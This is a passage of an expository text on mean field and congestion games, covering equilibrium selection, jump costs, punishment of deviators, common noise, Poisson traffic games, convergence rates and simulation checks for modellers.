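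Cecchin and Dianetti (2026), in *Convergence for Linear Quadratic Potential Mean Field Games*, prove a selection result for a class of games with this structure, using open-loop strategies. They show that the average position in the finite game's equilibrium is itself the solution of a control problem. A finite N adds a little noise and a small extra cost to this problem, and both vanish as N grows. In the limit, the average must therefore minimise a single function, the potential. For the food truck, the potential of ending at m is

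m² − 4·log cosh(m),

which is 0 in the middle and −1.31 at either side. The finite games therefore select the two sides, and by symmetry each has probability one half. This random limit is a weak equilibrium in Lacker's sense. If the crowd instead started with an average slightly to the right of 0, there would be a single minimiser, on the right, and the finite equilibria would converge to it.

The selected equilibria are worse for everyone than staying in the middle. Each person walks 1.92 and still ends up 1.92 short of the truck, at an extra cost of 3.67. The potential differs from the total cost, just as drivers on Pigou's roads behave as if they were minimising something other than total travel time.

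We still know little in general about which equilibria finite games select. Cecchin and Dianetti count only two earlier models with a proven selection result, one of which has just two states. They also find that, in the continuum game, common noise that shrinks to zero selects minimisers of the potential.

### Costs that jump

Suppose a reading room is worth 1 to each visitor if at most half of the population uses it, and −1 if more do. Staying at home is always worth 1. An even split is an equilibrium of the continuum game because everyone gets 1, the highest possible payoff.

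Now suppose an even number N of people each toss a coin to decide whether to go. A person who goes finds the room overfull exactly half of the time, so going is worth 0 on average, while staying at home is worth 1. Tossing the coin is therefore worth ½, and a person who switches to staying at home gains ½ however large N is. Fluctuations in the share attending shrink as N grows, but any excess over one half lowers the payoff from going by 2. If a fixed half of the people always went and the others never did, nobody would want to change. The continuum therefore gives the correct split, but having each person randomise independently in that proportion is not an approximate equilibrium of the finite game.

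As in the routing games, a jump can also leave the continuum with no equilibrium. In an example by Doncel and colleagues, everyone starts in state 1. Action b moves a player to state 2 at rate 1. Its payoff per unit of time is 1 while at most half of the population is in state 2, and −1 after that. Action a does nothing and has payoff 0. If everyone plays b until half have moved, at time log 2 ≈ 0.69, and then stops, the share in state 2 stays at one half and b is still better than a. If everyone continues, the share passes one half and a becomes better. The finite versions of this game have equilibria, but the continuum version has none for them to approach.

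### Punishing a single deviator

The same paper shows that equilibria of finite games can stay far from those of the continuum game even when costs are smooth. Each player is in state C (cooperate) or D (defect) and gets a chance to switch at random times, on average once per unit of time. If a share m_D of the population defects, the cost per unit of time is 1 + 2m_D for a cooperator and 2m_D for a defector. Defecting always lowers this cost by 1, so in the only mean-field equilibrium everyone chooses D whenever they can.

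In the finite game, suppose everyone starts in C and follows a different rule, which is to choose C as long as every player is in C and D otherwise. Costs t units of time ahead have weight e^(−βt), with β = 0.5. A player who keeps choosing C has a total cost of 1/β = 2. A player who switches to D has no cost at first, but the others soon follow, which brings the total to 2/(β(β + 1)) ≈ 2.67. So nobody switches, and everyone's cost is 2 for any large N. In the continuum game with the same starting position, the cost is 3.33.

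The threat works because everybody can see one defector among N players. In a continuum, a single defector has zero weight and leaves the distribution unchanged, so the other players have nothing to punish. With a fixed end date, this particular threat unravels from the last moment backward, but Doncel and colleagues restore it by adding a third action that players can use as punishment.

If players can base their actions only on their own state and the time, they cannot punish one another, and Doncel and colleagues prove that limits of finite equilibria are then always mean-field equilibria. Lacker's theorem allows players to watch each other, but the random jolts in that model make a deviation hard to distinguish from bad luck, so a threat of collective punishment cannot deter most of a large population at once. A modeller therefore needs to know whether people can identify a deviator and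 coordinate a response, which 20 regular users of a shared machine might manage but drivers on a motorway cannot.

### Common noise, large players and long games

In the meeting model, each journey time has a standard deviation of 5 minutes, so the average error across 10,000 people has a standard deviation of 3 seconds. But if a late train also delays everyone by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the standard deviation of the average error is at least 5 minutes, however many people there are.

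A continuum model can include this common noise if players respond to what they have learned so far about the random mean field. The C/N bound of Cardaliaguet and colleagues covers common noise of this kind. Using a deterministic mean field instead is a mistake, because random attendance in the cafeteria raised the equilibrium cost by half without changing average attendance.

A few large players cause a different problem. Suppose a freight company controls 20% of the traffic on Pigou's roads, where A takes an hour and B takes x hours, and tiny drivers make up the rest. The tiny drivers all use B. If the company sends a share y of all traffic along B, the total time of its trucks is

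y(0.8 + y) + (0.2 − y),

which is lowest at y = 0.1. It therefore sends half of its trucks along A to avoid slowing the other half. B takes 54 minutes, and the average journey is 0.91 hours instead of 1. Adding more tiny drivers does not change this as long as the company keeps its 20%. The standard pair of equations has no place for such a player, so the model must treat the company separately and let everyone else respond to it.

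Small errors can also grow over time when people's moves depend on where others are. Suppose that if a share ½ + y of people visit the first of two bars one evening, each person goes there the next evening with probability ½ + 2y, up to a maximum of 1. A continuum that starts evenly split stays evenly split. With 10,000 people, the share typically differs from one half by 0.5 percentage points on the first evening and by about 9 on the fifth. For the continuum to predict one more evening with the same accuracy, the population must be four times as large. A strategy that is optimal against an even split can therefore work well for a few evenings and badly after that. Discounting limits the resulting loss if later costs lose weight faster than the errors grow.

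### Small drivers and occasional drivers

*Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) shows that the right limit for congestion games played once depends on what makes each player small.

In the first setting, every player takes part but has little weight. Suppose n players with total weight d choose between two identical roads, so each has weight d/n. If they all toss coins, the load on each road is d/n times a binomial number of players. This load converges to d/2 as n grows. Coin tossing is one of many equilibria. In another kind, some players always use the first road, equally many always use the second, and the rest randomise. All these equilibria converge to the same even split, the Wardrop equilibrium.

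Cominetti and colleagues prove this convergence for general congestion games and for every sequence of equilibria, as long as all the weights tend to zero and total demand converges. Players may differ in weight and in the routes open to them. The price of anarchy can be 5/2 in finite games on some networks, but on a given network it also approaches the continuum game's value as the weights tend to zero.

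In the second setting, every car has a weight of 1 but is rarely on the road. Each of n potential drivers travels during a given ten-minute period with probability d/n. As n grows, the number of cars present converges to a Poisson random variable with mean d. On two identical roads, each road's traffic is Poisson with mean d/2. The traffic stays random in the limit because the average number of cars does not grow with n. If d = 20, each road carries 10 cars on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, whether there are a thousand potential drivers or a million.

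The average loads are still a Wardrop equilibrium, but with different travel times. A driver on a road where the number of other cars X is Poisson with mean x expects a travel time of E[c(1 + X)], where c(k) is the time with k cars. Suppose road A takes 30 minutes, B takes k²/10 minutes, and 20 cars are present on average. Treating the traffic as a fluid gives x²/10 = 30, so 17.3 cars use B. With Poisson traffic, the condition is

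[(1 + x)² + x]/10 = 30,

and only 15.9 cars use B on average. Busy periods slow B down by more than quiet periods speed it up, so it attracts fewer drivers.

The result is a *Poisson game*, which the economist Roger Myerson introduced to study large elections. The Poisson distribution is unusual in that a player who takes part learns nothing from this about how many others are taking part. In the cafeteria with a random volume, by contrast, being hungry was evidence of a busy day.

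Cominetti and colleagues compare the Poisson distribution with traffic counts from a road in Dublin on Thursday mornings in 2017 and 2018. The counts vary from week to week roughly as the distribution predicts. This supports a model with random traffic over one with a fixed flow, at least when congestion is moderate. Any large group of people who travel independently and rarely would produce similar counts, so the match is not evidence that drivers are in equilibrium.

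### How fast the examples converge

The table compares the errors in the meeting model, the concert queue and the two-road examples. The numerical values for the meeting model use the costs from the original example.

| Example | Difference from the continuum | Size | With N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | Share of people arriving after the scheduled time | γ/(αN) | 0.5 percentage points |
| Meeting | Typical variation in the start time | order 1/√N | about 50 seconds |
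| Concert queue | First and last arrival times, as a share of the session | at most order log N/√N | no useful bound |
| Pigou's roads | Average travel time when one driver uses A | 1/N − 1/N² | 36 seconds |
| Roads taking 2 and 1 + 2x, coin tosses | Gain from deviating | 1/(2N) | 0.005 |
| Road with a kink, coin tosses | Gain from deviating | about 0.1/√N hours | 40 seconds |

The errors of order 1/N apply to averages that depend smoothly on the mean field. Outcomes on a particular day fluctuate by order 1/√N, and if the dependence has a kink, these fluctuations can cause an error of the same order in the average. The continuum model can therefore predict when people will set out for a meeting at a much smaller N than it needs to predict when tomorrow's meeting will start.

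The bound for the concert queue is loose. With α = 2 and β = 1, the steps in Juneja and Shimkin's proof imply that, for 10,000 customers, between 33.3% and 45.5% arrive before the opening and the price of anarchy is between 2 and 2.73. For 100 customers, the same steps give no useful bounds. The true error comes from random fluctuations of about √N customers near the end of the session, so it is probably closer to 1/√N than to 1/N. The heavy-traffic theorem for strategic servers gives no convergence rate, so it cannot be placed in the table.

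### Checks for a particular model

When no useful bound exists, a modeller can estimate the gain from deviating by simulation:

1. Solve the continuum model and measure how much a player of zero weight could still gain. This is the error of the solver, and it should be much smaller than the effect of a finite N. In the Sioux Falls routing game it was nearly 6% of the trip.
2. Simulate N players who all use the resulting strategy, many times over.
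3. Find one player's best response to these simulated populations. The calculation must include the player's own weight, and the player may use only what they would know at the time of each choice.
4. Run new simulations with and without this deviation, keeping everyone else's random numbers the same, and average the difference in cost.
5. Repeat the test for several values of N.

The gains are small, so estimating them takes many simulations. When 100 drivers toss coins to choose between the roads that take 2 and 1 + 2x, a driver who instead always takes the first road gains 0.005 on average. The difference in travel time on a single simulated day has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so it takes about 5,000 days to estimate the gain with a standard error of 0.001.

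The new runs in step 4 keep selection from inflating the estimated gain. If a modeller tries 20 deviations that gain nothing and estimates each with an independent standard error of 0.001, the best of them will appear to gain about 0.002. Searching only some of the possible deviations can instead understate how much a player could gain by abandoning the strategy.

The error is of order 1/√N if quadrupling N halves the gain, and of order 1/N if it quarters the gain. A gain that levels off above zero suggests a jump in the costs, a large player, common noise that the continuum model omits, or an inaccurate solution. Repeating the test with a longer game shows whether errors accumulate.

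This test would not have revealed the problem with the food truck, because staying in the middle passes it. To look for other equilibria, a modeller can run the solver from several initial guesses. The modeller can also start the simulated crowd slightly off-centre and let people revise their plans as they watch each other. If the simulated crowd moves away from the computed equilibrium, a real crowd may too.

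A modeller can detect common noise in data before running a simulation. If drivers travel independently and each is unlikely to be on the road in a given interval, the variance of a traffic count should be close to its mean. If a road carries 400 cars on average in ten minutes, the standard deviation of the count should then be about 20. If the observed standard deviation is 60, the variance is 3,600 instead of 400, and nearly 90% of it comes from something that affects many drivers at once, such as the weather or a school holiday.
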